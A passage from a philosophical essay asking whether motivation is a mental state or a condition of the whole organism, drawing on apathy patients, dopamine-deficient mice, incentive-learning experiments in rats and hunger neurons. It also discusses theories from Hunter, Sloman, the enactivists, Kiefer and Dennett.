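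Patients with auto-activation deficit and patients with Parkinson's disease followed the instructions equally well, and their skin conductance responded similarly to the money. But only the Parkinson's patients adjusted their force to the sum at stake. The patients with auto-activation deficit could also squeeze hard, so the damage seems to have disconnected valuing a reward from working for it. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* similarly treats motivation as a separate function between emotion and action. However, skin conductance is a crude measure, because it shows that the money aroused the patients but not that they wanted it.

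*How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues, 2007) found that in people without such damage, the amount of money at stake affects grip force even when they can't report the amount. *Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions*, a 2026 experiment with 29 participants, also found that grip force depended on the sum people could win or lose. They squeezed slightly harder to win a large sum than to avoid losing one, by about 1.4 per cent of their maximum force. This replicates the ordinary effect of money on force, but not the absence of that effect in auto-activation deficit.

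### Losing drive and getting it back

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who had strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides of his brain. Much of the basal ganglia's output passes through this structure. KD recovered physically within days, had a normal IQ and didn't score as depressed on any of three scales. But he lost his job and never got round to claiming unemployment benefit. Although he had been a music enthusiast, he didn't set up his music system after moving flat because he "couldn't be bothered".

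In one test, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green and then had to move his eyes to a target. The reward started at 150 pence and fell by about 63 per cent every tenth of a second after the light turned green. Reacting to the light takes about 200 milliseconds, and by then the reward had fallen to 20 pence. To earn more, he had to guess when the light would change and risk a 10 pence fine for moving too soon. These early movements made up 42 per cent of healthy volunteers' responses but only 8 per cent of KD's.

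KD might just have disliked the risk, so a second test had no fines. A target appeared on the left or right, and a quick eye movement towards it earned money on only one side. The volunteers took 206 milliseconds to look towards the paying side and 219 to look towards the other, while KD took 235 and 236.

An hour after a dose of levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, KD took 211 milliseconds to look towards the paying side and 238 towards the other. The difference was no longer significant after four weeks without medication, but it returned on ropinirole, a drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors. On ropinirole he also talked more spontaneously and found a job. Levodopa had no comparable effect on healthy volunteers.

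KD is only one patient, and Adam and colleagues describe no placebo for him. His eye movements also don't show whether he had noticed, before he took the drug, which side was paying. But practice alone is unlikely to explain why his sensitivity to money came and went with his medication. Another case also supports the link between this kind of damage and lost initiative. In 2026, *A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental Disorder* described a patient who became mute and nearly motionless after strokes in the same structure, without the usual motor deficits. That patient also had seizures, which makes the case harder to interpret.

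LD regained his drive without help from levodopa, which his doctors tried at up to 750 milligrams a day. Between 15 and 36 months after his injury, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75 per cent. He chose films to watch, went shopping regularly and reported dreaming again. His memory and reasoning improved much less. On a memory test, he freely recalled five items after a delay at 15 months and three at 36 months, where about 14 is normal. He still needed help to plan anything complicated.

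KD had normal intelligence with very little drive, while LD regained much of his drive without regaining normal memory or planning. The two cases suggest that motivation and other mental abilities depend on partly different mechanisms. Riveros and colleagues link the difference to the location of the damage. LD's injuries were worse in the upper part of the basal ganglia, and the lower part, which they associate with motivation, was relatively spared. But his brain injury was diffuse, and some of his other abilities did improve, such as listing words that begin with a given letter.

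*Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people who still talk about their plans and often know what they want to do, but lack the drive to begin. In ordinary terms, they have desires that no longer lead them to act. A defender of the dispositional account of desire can reply that these people are still disposed to act, since they may act when prompted.

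Auto-activation deficit is a less clear case of knowledge without drive. LD had kept some of his knowledge, since he could answer questions about himself, but he seems to have made little use of it when alone. Someone who never starts thinking about tomorrow doesn't update his expectations of it either. Losing the ability to start things can therefore interrupt modelling as well as movement.

### Mice that starve beside food

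Genetic engineering allows a more controlled test. *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic* (1995) describes mice whose dopamine neurons lack an enzyme they need to make dopamine. Within weeks of birth, the mice barely move and stop eating. Without treatment, they starve to death at about three weeks old. A few minutes after an injection of levodopa, they become more active and eat more than ordinary mice.

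Szczypka, Rainey and colleagues (1999), in *Feeding behavior in dopamine-deficient mice*, gave such mice levodopa every day. Each dose kept them active for six to nine hours, during which they consumed most of their daily food and water. Three hours after the smallest dose that produced normal feeding, dopamine in the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, had risen to only about 9 per cent of its normal level.

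Mice without dopamine starve if left to feed themselves, but they can still tell a better drink from a worse one and choose it. In *Reward without Dopamine*, Cannon and Palmiter (2003) offered these mice sugar solution and water, counted their licks electronically, and found that they preferred the sugar.

Dopamine-deficient mice can also learn where food is. In 2005 Robinson, Sandstrom, Denenberg and Palmiter gave such mice caffeine, which makes them active without dopamine, and let them find food in a T-shaped maze. On a later day, the experimenters restored the mice's dopamine with levodopa, and their behaviour showed that they had learned where the food was. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a commentary on the experiment, concludes that learning about rewards doesn't require dopamine, at least in mice that have had caffeine. This is a difficulty for Schroeder's account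 of desire, which identifies the dopamine system with reward-based learning. But the caffeine had made the mice active enough to reach the food, so they had some motivation while they learned.

A stronger hunger signal doesn't make up for the missing dopamine. Fat cells release the hormone leptin, which normally restrains appetite, so mice that can't make it overeat and become obese. *Dopamine is required for hyperphagia in Lepob/ob mice* reports that such mice don't overeat if they also lack dopamine. An animal can therefore need food, and have the signals that usually accompany that need, without eating much.

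However, *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents* notes that severe dopamine loss eliminates nearly all motivated behaviour, and suggests that dopamine highlights any stimulus that calls for a voluntary response. So mice without dopamine may have lost something more general than a desire for food. How dopamine signalling is restored also seems to matter. According to *Dysregulation of dopamine signaling in the dorsal striatum inhibits feeding*, the mice eat adequately again when a virus restores dopamine production in neurons that reach the upper striatum, but not when given apomorphine, a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors directly. Neurons can release dopamine at particular moments, whereas a drug in the bloodstream acts continuously.

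### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge explains results like these by separating "wanting" from "liking". Liking is an immediate reaction to something pleasant. Experimenters can measure it in rats, which lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste bitter quinine. Wanting, which he also calls *incentive salience*, is the pull of a reward, or of a cue that predicts it. He often puts both words in quotation marks because neither state has to be conscious. Wanting in this sense also differs from the ordinary desire for an outcome that someone has thought about and judged to be good.

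In 1998 Berridge and Terry Robinson reported an experiment on rats that had lost up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the striatum. The rats' *liking* was intact, since their faces still responded normally to sugar and quinine, and the animals could still learn to dislike a taste.

Extra dopamine increases wanting but also leaves liking unchanged. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with 10 per cent of the usual amount of a protein that clears dopamine away, which left them with 70 per cent more dopamine between their neurons. They pursued a sweet reward along a runway more eagerly than ordinary mice, but their facial reactions to sugar showed no greater liking. In another experiment, when Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues blocked animals' dopamine receptors, a cue for a reward no longer increased the animals' efforts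 to get it.

Morillo's view that desire is pleasure is harder to defend if pleasure and pursuit can change separately. Carruthers could reply that the pleasure in a desire is a response to an imagined outcome, whereas a rat's facial expressions show its response to sugar already in its mouth. The experiments therefore count more directly against the idea that animals pursue things in proportion to how much they enjoy getting them.

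There are alternatives to Berridge's interpretation of dopamine. *Putting desire on a budget* describes work by John Salamone in which changing dopamine altered how hard animals would work for the food they preferred, but not which foods they preferred when they could eat freely. On this view, an animal without dopamine may value food as much as before but be much less willing to work for it.

These two explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose a man will squeeze a handle only if the reward outweighs the effort. If the effort counts as 4 and the rewards as 6 and 10, he will squeeze for either reward. If an illness halves the value of the rewards to him, to 3 and 5, he will squeeze only for the larger one. He will make the same choices if the illness instead doubles the weight he gives the effort, to 8. Either change could explain a finding reported in the 2026 review *Neurochemical drivers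 of effort*, that unmedicated people with early Parkinson's disease grip less hard than healthy people, particularly when little is at stake.

Researchers can estimate the effects of reward and effort separately if they vary the two independently and make assumptions about how consistent people's choices are. *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment* (2025) used such a task and found that depressed people with Parkinson's disease were less motivated by rewards but no more put off by effort. Dopamine treatment did not correct this. *Fronto-motor circuits linked to effort-based decision-making and apathy in healthy subjects* (2025) associates sensitivity to reward and sensitivity to effort with different brain circuits. Motivation probably has several parts, and dopamine may not affect them all.

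Tests of which drink rodents prefer are less conclusive than records of their facial reactions. A 2026 experiment, *D2 autoreceptors gate vulnerability to cocaine use disorder*, altered the receptors that dopamine neurons use to limit their own activity, and found no significant difference between groups of mice in their preference for sugar solution over water. But *What can rodent models tell us about apathy and associated neuropsychiatric symptoms* reviewed sugar tests in animals with dopamine lesions and found no clear overall result. Some experimenters had first deprived the animals of food or water, which could have changed the animals' motivation as well as their pleasure.

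The psychologist and neuroscientist Edmund Rolls places motivation and emotion closer together. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he defines motivational states as those in which an animal acts to get an expected reward or avoid a punisher, and emotional states as those that follow when the reward or punisher does or doesn't arrive. He thinks the same genes and brain systems define the rewards for both. This allows some separation between wanting and liking, since an animal could value a reward through one system and need another to start moving towards it.

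### When a need doesn't change what an animal does

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied how a bodily need comes to affect an action. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an online essay, describes their classic experiment. Hungry rats learned that pressing a lever gave them sugar-water and that pulling a chain gave them food pellets. The experimenters then tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected so that the rats couldn't learn anything new by drinking or eating during the test.

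When thirsty, these rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although one would expect a thirsty rat to choose the lever. Other rats had sampled sugar-water and pellets before their training, without a lever or chain. Those that had sampled them while thirsty later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, but those that had sampled them only while hungry did not.

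Dickinson and Balleine call this *incentive learning*. An animal learns how good a food or drink is in a particular bodily state by consuming it in that state. Hunger works similarly. Rats trained to press a lever for food when hungry kept pressing it frequently when full, unless they had already had the chance to eat that food when full. Rats trained when full pressed slowly when they became hungry.

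The thirsty rats needed water and had learned in training that the lever produced a drink, but they still did not favour the lever. A Humean might say that they wanted to relieve their thirst but did not believe that sugar-water would do it. Dickinson and Balleine would say that the rats had not yet learned the value of sugar-water when thirsty. Both explanations predict that drinking sugar-water while thirsty will make the rats more likely to favour the lever, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other. On either explanation, the need for water alone did not determine the value of pressing the lever.

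Behaviour can also stop depending on an outcome's value. Rolls explains that an animal that has only recently learned to work for a food will stop working for it at the next opportunity if it is first fed that food until it is full. After enough practice, the behaviour becomes a habit, which the usual stimulus triggers even if the animal no longer values the food. The result in recently trained animals is consistent with incentive learning, because an animal that eats a food until it is full has also tasted the food in that state.

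### The Dead Sea salt experiment

In an experiment Robinson and Berridge published in 2013, rats responded to a new need immediately. The rats had never lacked salt. From time to time, a small metal stick came out of the wall of a rat's cage while a sound played. After eight seconds the stick withdrew, and a device squirted extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats found this disgusting and began to avoid the stick, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall.

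The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that produce severe salt deprivation. The next time the stick appeared, the rats rushed to it and gnawed at it, though no salt water followed. They had never tasted the salt water when they might have found it pleasant.

This is hard to explain if a rat had learned only how bad the stick was. Suppose the rat stored a single value for the stick, −1, and after each squirt moved it a tenth of the way towards the salt's current value. If salt was now worth +1, the stick's value would not become positive until the seventh squirt. But the rats changed their behaviour before receiving any of these squirts. They must have learned something about what the stick predicted, the taste of salt, which stayed the same when the value of salt changed.

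Rats probably don't have to learn that salt is good when they need it. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (Rolls, 2023) lists the taste of salt as a reward during salt deficiency, one of perhaps a hundred rewards and punishers that genes specify. A severe lack of salt can kill, so an animal that had to find the remedy by trial and error might not survive.

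### Why salt changed behaviour and thirst didn't

The two experiments seem to conflict. Thirsty rats had to learn what sugar-water was worth to them, while rats short of salt responded as if they already knew what salt was worth. One common explanation is that pressing a lever is an action, which a rat chooses based on the learned value of its outcome, while the stick was a cue, which a change in the rat's need could directly make attractive. If so, the same rat could be drawn to a cue for a drink without having any more reason than before to press a lever for it.

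*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* proposes another explanation for the difference, in which an innate circuit combines a prediction of a particular bodily event, such as tasting salt, with the body's current need. If the prediction reaches that circuit, the animal's motivation can change immediately. But these predictions fade quickly when the outcome is more than a few seconds or steps away. The animal then has to rely on a more general prediction of how good its plan is, which it can learn only from experience. The essay offers this as a hypothesis and doesn't claim to have ruled out other explanations.

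In Balleine's first experiment, published in 1992, the rats had to open a flap to reach the food after pressing the lever. Opening the flap is an action, but it changed with hunger the way responses to the stick changed with salt deprivation.

| What the rat responds to | What happens before it eats or drinks | Must it first taste the outcome in the new state? |
|---|---|---|
| Stick that predicts salt | Eight seconds pass, and the salt arrives in its mouth | No |
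| Lever that gives food or drink | It walks to the tray and opens a flap | Yes |
| Flap in front of food | It puts its head in and eats | No |

Some rats that had trained when hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but didn't then open the flap. Rats that had trained when full pressed slowly when they were hungry, but often opened the flap.

So the difference between a cue and an action can't be the whole explanation, unless opening the flap was a response to a cue. It may have been, since the flap could have smelled of food. In a more systematic study in 1995, the experimenters found that incentive learning had a small effect on responses with almost immediate outcomes and a larger effect on responses with more distant ones. A direct test would leave a gap between the stick and the salt. If rats then approached the stick only after they had tasted salt while deprived of it,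 distance would be responsible, because the stick would still be a cue.

On both explanations, regulation depends on what the rats have learned. A need for salt can make a rat approach the stick only if the rat has learned that the stick predicts salt. But this learning alone didn't attract the rats, which avoided the stick until their need for salt changed.

### Hunger neurons that respond before the meal

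In mice, some of the neurons that promote eating are AgRP neurons, which are named after a protein they make and are found in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. They become more active when a mouse lacks energy, and artificially activating them makes even a well-fed mouse eat. If hunger worked like a simple thermostat, these neurons would stay active until food had started to restore the body's energy.

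In 2015 Yiming Chen, Zachary Knight and colleagues recorded the activity of these neurons through an optical fibre in awake, hungry mice. When the mice detected food, the neurons' activity dropped within seconds, before the mice had eaten any. The size of the drop depended on how appetising the food was and how hungry the mouse was. The fibre measured the combined activity of many neurons, so it didn't show that every neuron fell silent. Nicholas Betley, Scott Sternson and colleagues independently found in the same year that food-related cues rapidly reduced the neurons' activity.

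An inborn reflex to the smell of food, like the cow's reflex to cold air, might explain part of this, but it couldn't explain a mouse's response to a cue it had learned to associate with food. Later experiments also suggest that the body adjusts the early response according to what the animal eats. In 2017 Su, Alhadeff and Betley reported that the neurons stay quiet for long only if calories reach the gut.

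Thirst neurons also respond early. Zimmerman, Knight and colleagues found in 2016 that neurons in another part of the mouse brain combine signals from the mouth with information about the concentration of the blood, so they can adjust to a drink before the water reaches the blood. This would help explain why thirst fades so quickly. An animal that kept drinking until its blood returned to normal would drink too much.

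Hunger neurons become quiet just as a mouse starts to eat, but they can have a lasting effect on how rewarding food is. In a 2016 study, Chen, Knight and colleagues activated the neurons before giving mice food and stopped when the food arrived, and the mice still ate eagerly for tens of minutes. It is less clear whether the neurons' activity is itself unpleasant. Betley and colleagues found that mice avoided things associated with it, whereas Chen and colleagues found that mice would work to produce it.

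These recordings make it difficult to divide an animal into a body that regulates and a mind that predicts. The neurons that help regulate the body's energy respond to food before the animal eats it, and they correct that response if the food turns out to have no calories.

### What a dissociation can establish

KD lost most of his drive but kept his intelligence. His case supports the view that motivation lies outside the mind only if his mind was still intact, which assumes that intelligence is all there is to a mind. That assumption is the first premise of the numbered argument, and the argument's critics deny it.

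The same kind of evidence would also rule out abilities that are clearly mental. LD regained much of his drive while his memory remained poor, and nobody would conclude from this that memory is not mental. After a stroke, some people can no longer recognise faces but can still read, and others can no longer read but can still recognise faces. The two abilities must depend on partly different mechanisms, yet both are mental. Motivation and modelling can also fail separately, which shows that they are different but not that either belongs only to the body.

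## Whether motivation belongs to the mind or to the organism

The conclusion of the numbered argument is that motivation is a state of the organism and not of the mind. Its premises are that the mind is what models, that regulation is distinct from modelling, and that motivation is part of regulation. The argument depends on these premises because brain damage can't show that motivation lies outside the mind.

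### Who denies that wanting is mental

Few philosophers have held anything like this conclusion, but David Hunter is a clear exception. In *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting* (2023), he argues that to want something is simply to lack something one needs, so a geranium in dry soil wants water, and a rusting gear wants oil, in the same sense that a hungry person wants food. He doesn't think wanting represents anything or has to involve feeling, and he writes that it has "none of the characteristic marks of the mental".

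According to Hunter, what a thing needs depends on what it takes to be a good thing of its kind. A knife needs to be sharp because good knives are sharp, but a galaxy needs nothing because no galaxy is a better galaxy than any other. People belong to many kinds at once, so a woman may need sleep as a human being and patience as a teacher. But she can't acquire needs just by joining a kind. If Susan decides to become an assassin, Hunter thinks she may not need the compact weapon that a good assassin would have, because she ought not to be one.

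An obvious objection is that people often want things they don't need, such as ice cream, and may not want the exercise they do need. Hunter replies that everybody needs a little joy at times, which ice cream can provide, and that someone who says he doesn't want to exercise may only mean that he wishes he didn't need to. The first reply stretches "need" to cover almost anything a person might enjoy. The second implies, as Hunter accepts, that a person can be wrong when he sincerely says he doesn't want something.

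Matthews and Cohen describe a husband who wants what he already has. He has an olive, knows he has it, and tries to keep it. On Hunter's account he can't want the olive, since he doesn't lack it, just as a sharp knife doesn't want sharpness. One could answer that he really wants a future in which he has kept the olive, and he doesn't have that yet. Matthews and Cohen see no reason to think the goal of his efforts is the only thing he wants.

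"Want" and "need" also behave differently when one thing has two names, as David Wiggins pointed out in *Claims of Need*. A sailor with scurvy needs vitamin C. Vitamin C is ascorbic acid, so he needs ascorbic acid, even if he has never heard of it. But Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and didn't want to marry his mother, even though Jocasta was his mother. What people want depends partly on how they think of it. Hunter could say that this is true only of what people *believe* they want, but then those beliefs would explain most of what other philosophers use desires to explain. It seems right that "want" has several senses and that Hunter is describing only one of them, a suggestion for which he admits some sympathy.

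Even if Hunter is right about wanting, his view doesn't support the numbered argument, because he also denies that wanting has any special connection with motivation. On his account, a thirsty woman acts on her *knowledge* that she lacks water she needs, just as she might act on any other fact. Her want is outside her mind, but she goes to the tap because of something she knows.

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner also denied that motivation is mental. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he wrote that a drive such as hunger is neither a psychic nor a physiological state. He treated "drive" as a convenient term for how depriving or feeding an animal affects its behaviour. But Skinner also refused to explain behaviour by inner beliefs, so his position doesn't support the view that models are mental but motivation is not.

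### Four marks of the mental

Whether motivation is mental depends on what makes a state mental. A nurse near the end of a night shift, for example, needs sleep and feels a pull towards the chair in the corner. She also wants a transfer to day shifts and intends to stay on the ward until seven.

One proposed mark of the mental is having content, or being about something. Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher, held that every mental state is directed at something, whether or not that thing exists. The nurse's desire is about a transfer that may never happen, and her intention is about staying until seven. Her need for sleep isn't about anything, but consists in the harm she will suffer if she doesn't sleep. The pull towards the chair seems directed at sitting down, but drowsiness can also be a general heaviness with no object.

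Functionalists look instead at what a state does in combination with other states. The nurse's desire for a transfer will lead her to write to the matron if she believes that the matron decides on transfers, and to a committee if she comes to believe that a committee decides. Her need for sleep doesn't combine with her beliefs in this way. It slows her reactions whatever she believes. The pull has both kinds of effect. It may lead her to the chair because she believes the chair is free, but it also makes her eyelids droop whatever she believes.

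Another test is whether reasoning can change the state. If the nurse learns that her shift ends at six, she will stop intending to stay until seven. If she learns that day shifts pay much less, she may stop wanting a transfer, though a Humean would say that this depends on a further desire, such as a desire for money, that she didn't reach by reasoning. Thinking of good reasons to stay awake doesn't make her less drowsy or reduce her need for sleep. But this test can't be a requirement for everything mental, because a toothache doesn't respond to reasons either.

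Finally, some philosophers think that a mental state must be conscious. John Locke, in the seventeenth century, identified wanting something with feeling uneasy without it. Roughley finds this plausible for hunger and thirst but not for wanting in general. A woman wondering what to do on the first morning of a holiday is more likely to picture things she might do than to check herself for signs of discomfort. Requiring that a desire be felt would also exclude standing desires, which people keep while they sleep. John Searle proposed a weaker test, that a mental state must be of a kind that could become conscious. The nurse's desire meets this test, but her need for sleep doesn't, because what she feels is drowsiness, which strong coffee might remove while she needed sleep as much as ever.

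| Mark | Need | Urge | Desire | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a content | No | Usually, but it may be vague | Yes | Yes |
| Works together with beliefs | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Open to reasoning | No | Rarely | Often, though perhaps not the most basic ones | Yes |
| Conscious, or could be | No, though one can know about it | Usually | Yes | Yes |

The tests give the most conflicting results for urges. Judged by feeling, the pull towards the chair is a better example of a mental state than a desire the nurse has had for months and seldom thinks about, but judged by openness to reasons, it is a much worse one.

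The first premise of the numbered argument would add modelling to this list. "The mind is what models" could mean only that minds do the modelling. A mind could then also contain motives, just as a kitchen is where people cook but can also contain a washing machine. The conclusion requires the stricter claim that the mind consists only of models.

Predictive theorists who hold that the brain only predicts come closest to the stricter claim. But they think desires are predictions, so they reject the second premise and count desire as part of the mind. Carruthers, who treats much of desire as information about value, would also count it as part of the mind. The best reasons for accepting the first premise therefore tend to be reasons for rejecting another premise.

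Modelling doesn't seem to be enough for a mind, either. The computers at a weather service hold estimates of wind and pressure all over the world and correct them every few hours with new readings. Few people would say this gives them minds.

### The mind as a control system

In *The Mind as a Control System* (1993), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman described a mind as a control system with many coexisting states that affect one another. He called the state of a thermostat's sensor belief-like and the setting of its knob desire-like, but he thought that more complicated systems also have states that fit neither description well, such as moods and long-term attitudes.

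Sloman's earlier work on motives explains how they can control thinking as well as movement. He distinguished a motive's importance from its *insistence*, which is its power to interrupt its owner's thinking. A man filling in a tax form may have a mildly itchy foot and a passport that expires next week. Renewing the passport is more important, but the itch is more insistent, so he thinks about his foot. Because such motives help to determine what a mind models and when, excluding them from the mind would exclude much of what directs its attention.

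If Sloman is right, the function of a mind is regulation, and modelling is one way it regulates. But neither control nor modelling is enough to make something a mind. A kidney regulates the salt in the blood, and nobody thinks it has a mind. Sloman answered that no single line separates minds from other control systems, and that researchers should study which combinations of states a system can have. This makes it harder to say where minds begin, but it gives no reason to exclude motives from the mental states of a system that clearly has a mind.

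In *An Integration of Motivation and Cognition*, Bickhard objects to separating motivation from cognition. He points out that living things are always exchanging matter and energy with their surroundings, so they don't need anything extra to energise them. Psychologists often have to add such a thing because they picture cognition as a store of inert representations. For Bickhard, the question is what determines what an organism does next. A bacterium that can either swim on or tumble faces a simple version of this problem. More complex animals have many options, and to choose well they have to anticipate how each would turn out. Bickhard treats anticipation as the representational aspect of this process and selection as the motivational aspect.

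He argues that motivation and cognition must be closely integrated because they evolved and develop together. This doesn't establish that they are a single process, since hearts and lungs also evolved together and are different organs. His point about inertness is better. If an animal is always doing something, a motive need not be a separate push from the body that sets an idle mind to work.

### A condition of the whole animal

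The study of animal behaviour provides the most detailed biological support for the third premise, that motivation is part of regulation. The ethologist David McFarland treated an animal's motivational state as a condition of the whole animal. In a scheme he published with Richard Sibly in 1975, each internal condition that affects behaviour, such as a shortage of water, has its own scale, and so does each relevant thing the animal perceives, such as a nearby pool. The motivational state is the animal's position on all these scales at once.

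Suppose an animal's tendency to drink is its shortage of water multiplied by the strength of the signs of water around it. The tendency is 16 if the shortage is 8 and the signs are at 2, or if both are at 4, so a very thirsty animal by a damp patch may behave like a less thirsty one beside a puddle. Baerends and colleagues found a similar pattern in guppies in 1955. Male guppies court large females more readily than small ones, but a male whose markings show that he is very ready to mate courts a small female as vigorously as a less ready male courts a large one.

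An animal's behaviour also changes its state. A dove that eats dry grain becomes less hungry but thirstier, until it leaves the grain and drinks. McFarland thought much of behaviour was a continual trade-off of this kind, and doubted that animals needed to represent a goal to make such trade-offs. No single part of the dove is its motivation to drink, so it is natural to ascribe the motivation to the whole dove. But some of McFarland's scales measure what the dove perceives. If perceiving a pool is a kind of modelling, then the dove's motivation is a condition of the whole animal that includes part of its model.

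*Enactivism* is the view that minds develop from the activity by which living things maintain themselves. Enactivists use this activity to explain why there are standards that an animal can fail to meet. A heart can pump badly, for example, whereas no such standard applies to a planet's orbit. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain these standards by how the body is organised now. The liver, lungs and blood vessels depend on the heart's pumping, and the heart in turn depends on them. Millikan explains the standards by history instead, so on her view, if lightning assembled a woman in a swamp, her heart would have no function. On the enactive view, it would have one as soon as it started to keep her alive.

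Survival alone seems to provide one standard, which an organism either meets or doesn't. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that to do better or worse while alive, an organism must also monitor its condition and regulate it before reaching the limit of survival. A bacterium with enough food for ten minutes and one with enough for a day are both alive. For Di Paolo, the first is doing worse by its own standards only if it can respond to the fact that it is heading for starvation.

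People also want many things that don't help them to survive. Barandiaran and Rama reply that habits form a second organisation, which depends on the body's metabolism but has standards of its own. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that cuts it deeper. A single habit is more like a parasite than a person, but many habits that support one another can form a way of life. A cellist who hurts her finger may be in no danger, but the injury can disrupt her practice, her teaching and her evenings playing in a quartet with friends, which all helped to sustain one another.

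Barandiaran and Rama count behaviour as goal-directed only if the agent starts it in relation to a goal, adjusts it when something interferes, and ends it for a reason that makes sense given the goal, such as having succeeded. They apply these conditions to a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants. A baby repeatedly finds a toy in place A, then watches someone hide it in place B, but reaches for A again. On their account, the baby has a goal and errs because it fails to coordinate that goal with the way of reaching that it has developed. The baby has failed by its own standards as well as the experimenter's. This gives their account an advantage over the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, in which an observer supplies the goal.

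A web of habits can also sustain a habit that the person wants to break. Smoking may support a woman's coffee breaks and several of her friendships, so quitting would disrupt all of them. The enactive account explains well why she feels drawn to smoke, but it has more trouble explaining why her new wish to stop, which doesn't yet fit any of her habits, should count as what she really wants.

### Whether wanting requires being alive

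Nave (2022) argues in *Every body's gotta eat* that a system can regulate something without having a goal. Her example is the centre near Reading that controls Britain's electricity grid and keeps it at 400 kilovolts. If demand rises, the centre can have a power station in Snowdonia release water from a mountain reservoir. The centre itself runs on electricity, so it depends on its own success. But if the power fails, its wires and transistors stay as they were, and it can start again when the power returns. A cell's membrane and enzymes, by contrast, break down unless the cell keeps repairing and replacing them. Nave concludes that only a system that rebuilds itself in this way can have its own existence as a goal.

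However, some living things seem to survive a halt, such as the human embryos that clinics freeze for years and then thaw. Nave could reply that a frozen embryo isn't pursuing anything until it thaws. But its parts can stay intact without activity while frozen, as the control centre's can, so the contrast holds only under ordinary conditions. A cell's goal of continuing to exist is also very different from a woman's wish for her friend to recover. Nave's account may explain how goals arose at all, but leave most human desires to some other theory.

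Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, ties desire to the physics of living things. He compares life to a fire, where the logs are arranged to let air in at the bottom, but the arrangement only channels the burning. In living things, similar constraints on the flow of energy also store information, and Kiefer thinks they amount to states such as knowing and remembering. These states are easy to build, in his view, because almost any lasting trace can serve as a record. He thinks desires are harder to build because they have to produce movement from within.

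He therefore connects desire with entropy, which here measures how varied a system's states and actions are. One of his examples is *empowerment*, which is high when an agent's actions make a large difference to what happens next. If A is the agent's action and S is the state that follows, the quantity to maximise is the information they share:

I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S) is the entropy of the states, and H(S|A) is the entropy that remains when the action is known. Suppose a rabbit stands where four tunnels meet, takes each equally often, and always ends up in the one it chose. H(S) is 2 bits and H(S|A) is 0, so the shared information, H(S) − H(S|A), is 2 bits. If the tunnels collapse and the rabbit can't move, both terms are 0, and so is the difference. If a flood sweeps it into a random tunnel whatever it does, both terms are 2 bits and the difference is again 0. An agent that seeks empowerment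 will therefore prefer places where it has many options and can control which one it gets.

A computer can simulate a rabbit that seeks empowerment, so the formula alone can't distinguish living agents from digital ones. Kiefer adds the physical condition that the system's own thermodynamics must directly carry out its thinking. A digital computer suppresses small physical fluctuations, so a transistor counts as on or off despite slight changes in voltage. In living things, he argues, large-scale behaviour grows out of small-scale fluctuations. He concludes that today's software agents have no real desires.

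Kiefer comes closest here to the second and third premises, because he gives knowing and wanting different physical bases. But movement from within isn't enough for wanting, since a hot gas has that too. Kiefer would say that the right constraints have to shape the motion. Brains, however, suppress many small fluctuations, as computers do, because a nerve cell usually either fires fully or doesn't fire. He still needs to argue that the remaining difference between brains and computers matters to desire, and isn't just a difference in how they are built.

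*Desire homuncularism* proposes instead that a system can really care about something only if it has parts that care in simpler ways. Dennett had long explained intelligence by dividing a mind into teams of simpler agents, or homunculi, until the simplest were mere mechanisms. In 2017 he suggested that genuine minds need parts with their own simple forms of caring and agency. He drew on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, whose simplest case is a pair of processes that would each soon run down alone but last longer together, because each limits how fast the other runs down.

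The abstract compares a company with a club. A company that aims only at profit still does so after replacing its accountant. But suppose a walking club has six members who like hills and four who like pubs, so its walks cross hills and end at pubs. If the four pub-lovers leave, the club's goal changes, because it was a compromise between what the members wanted. It is also harder to fake meeting the club's goal, because someone would have to fool every walker, whereas they could fake the company's profit by changing figures in a spreadsheet.

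A person is like the club in that illness or hunger can change what she wants. But she is also like the company, since a surgeon can replace her kidney, with its millions of cells, without changing her ambitions. It is also hard to see what her cells could care about that would add up to wanting a friend in another country to recover. *Desire homuncularism* gives a promising account of why some goals seem more deeply rooted than others, but it doesn't show that only systems with caring parts can have goals. Its requirement concerns how the parts work together, so an artificial system could in principle meet it.

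### From the organism to outside the mind

If motivation is a condition of the whole living animal, then it isn't a state of the mind, according to the numbered argument. Neither the enactivists nor Kiefer draws this conclusion, because they think that minds arise from life. *Desire homuncularism* goes further and makes caring a requirement for having a mind.

Beliefs belong to the whole animal too. Maxwell Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a philosopher, argued in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) that it makes no sense to say that a brain believes, decides or wants. On their view, a woman's belief that the train is late belongs to her rather than to her cortex. They used the term *mereological fallacy* for the mistake of ascribing to a part what only the whole can have. If they are right, saying that thirst belongs to the organism doesn't distinguish thirst from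 belief.

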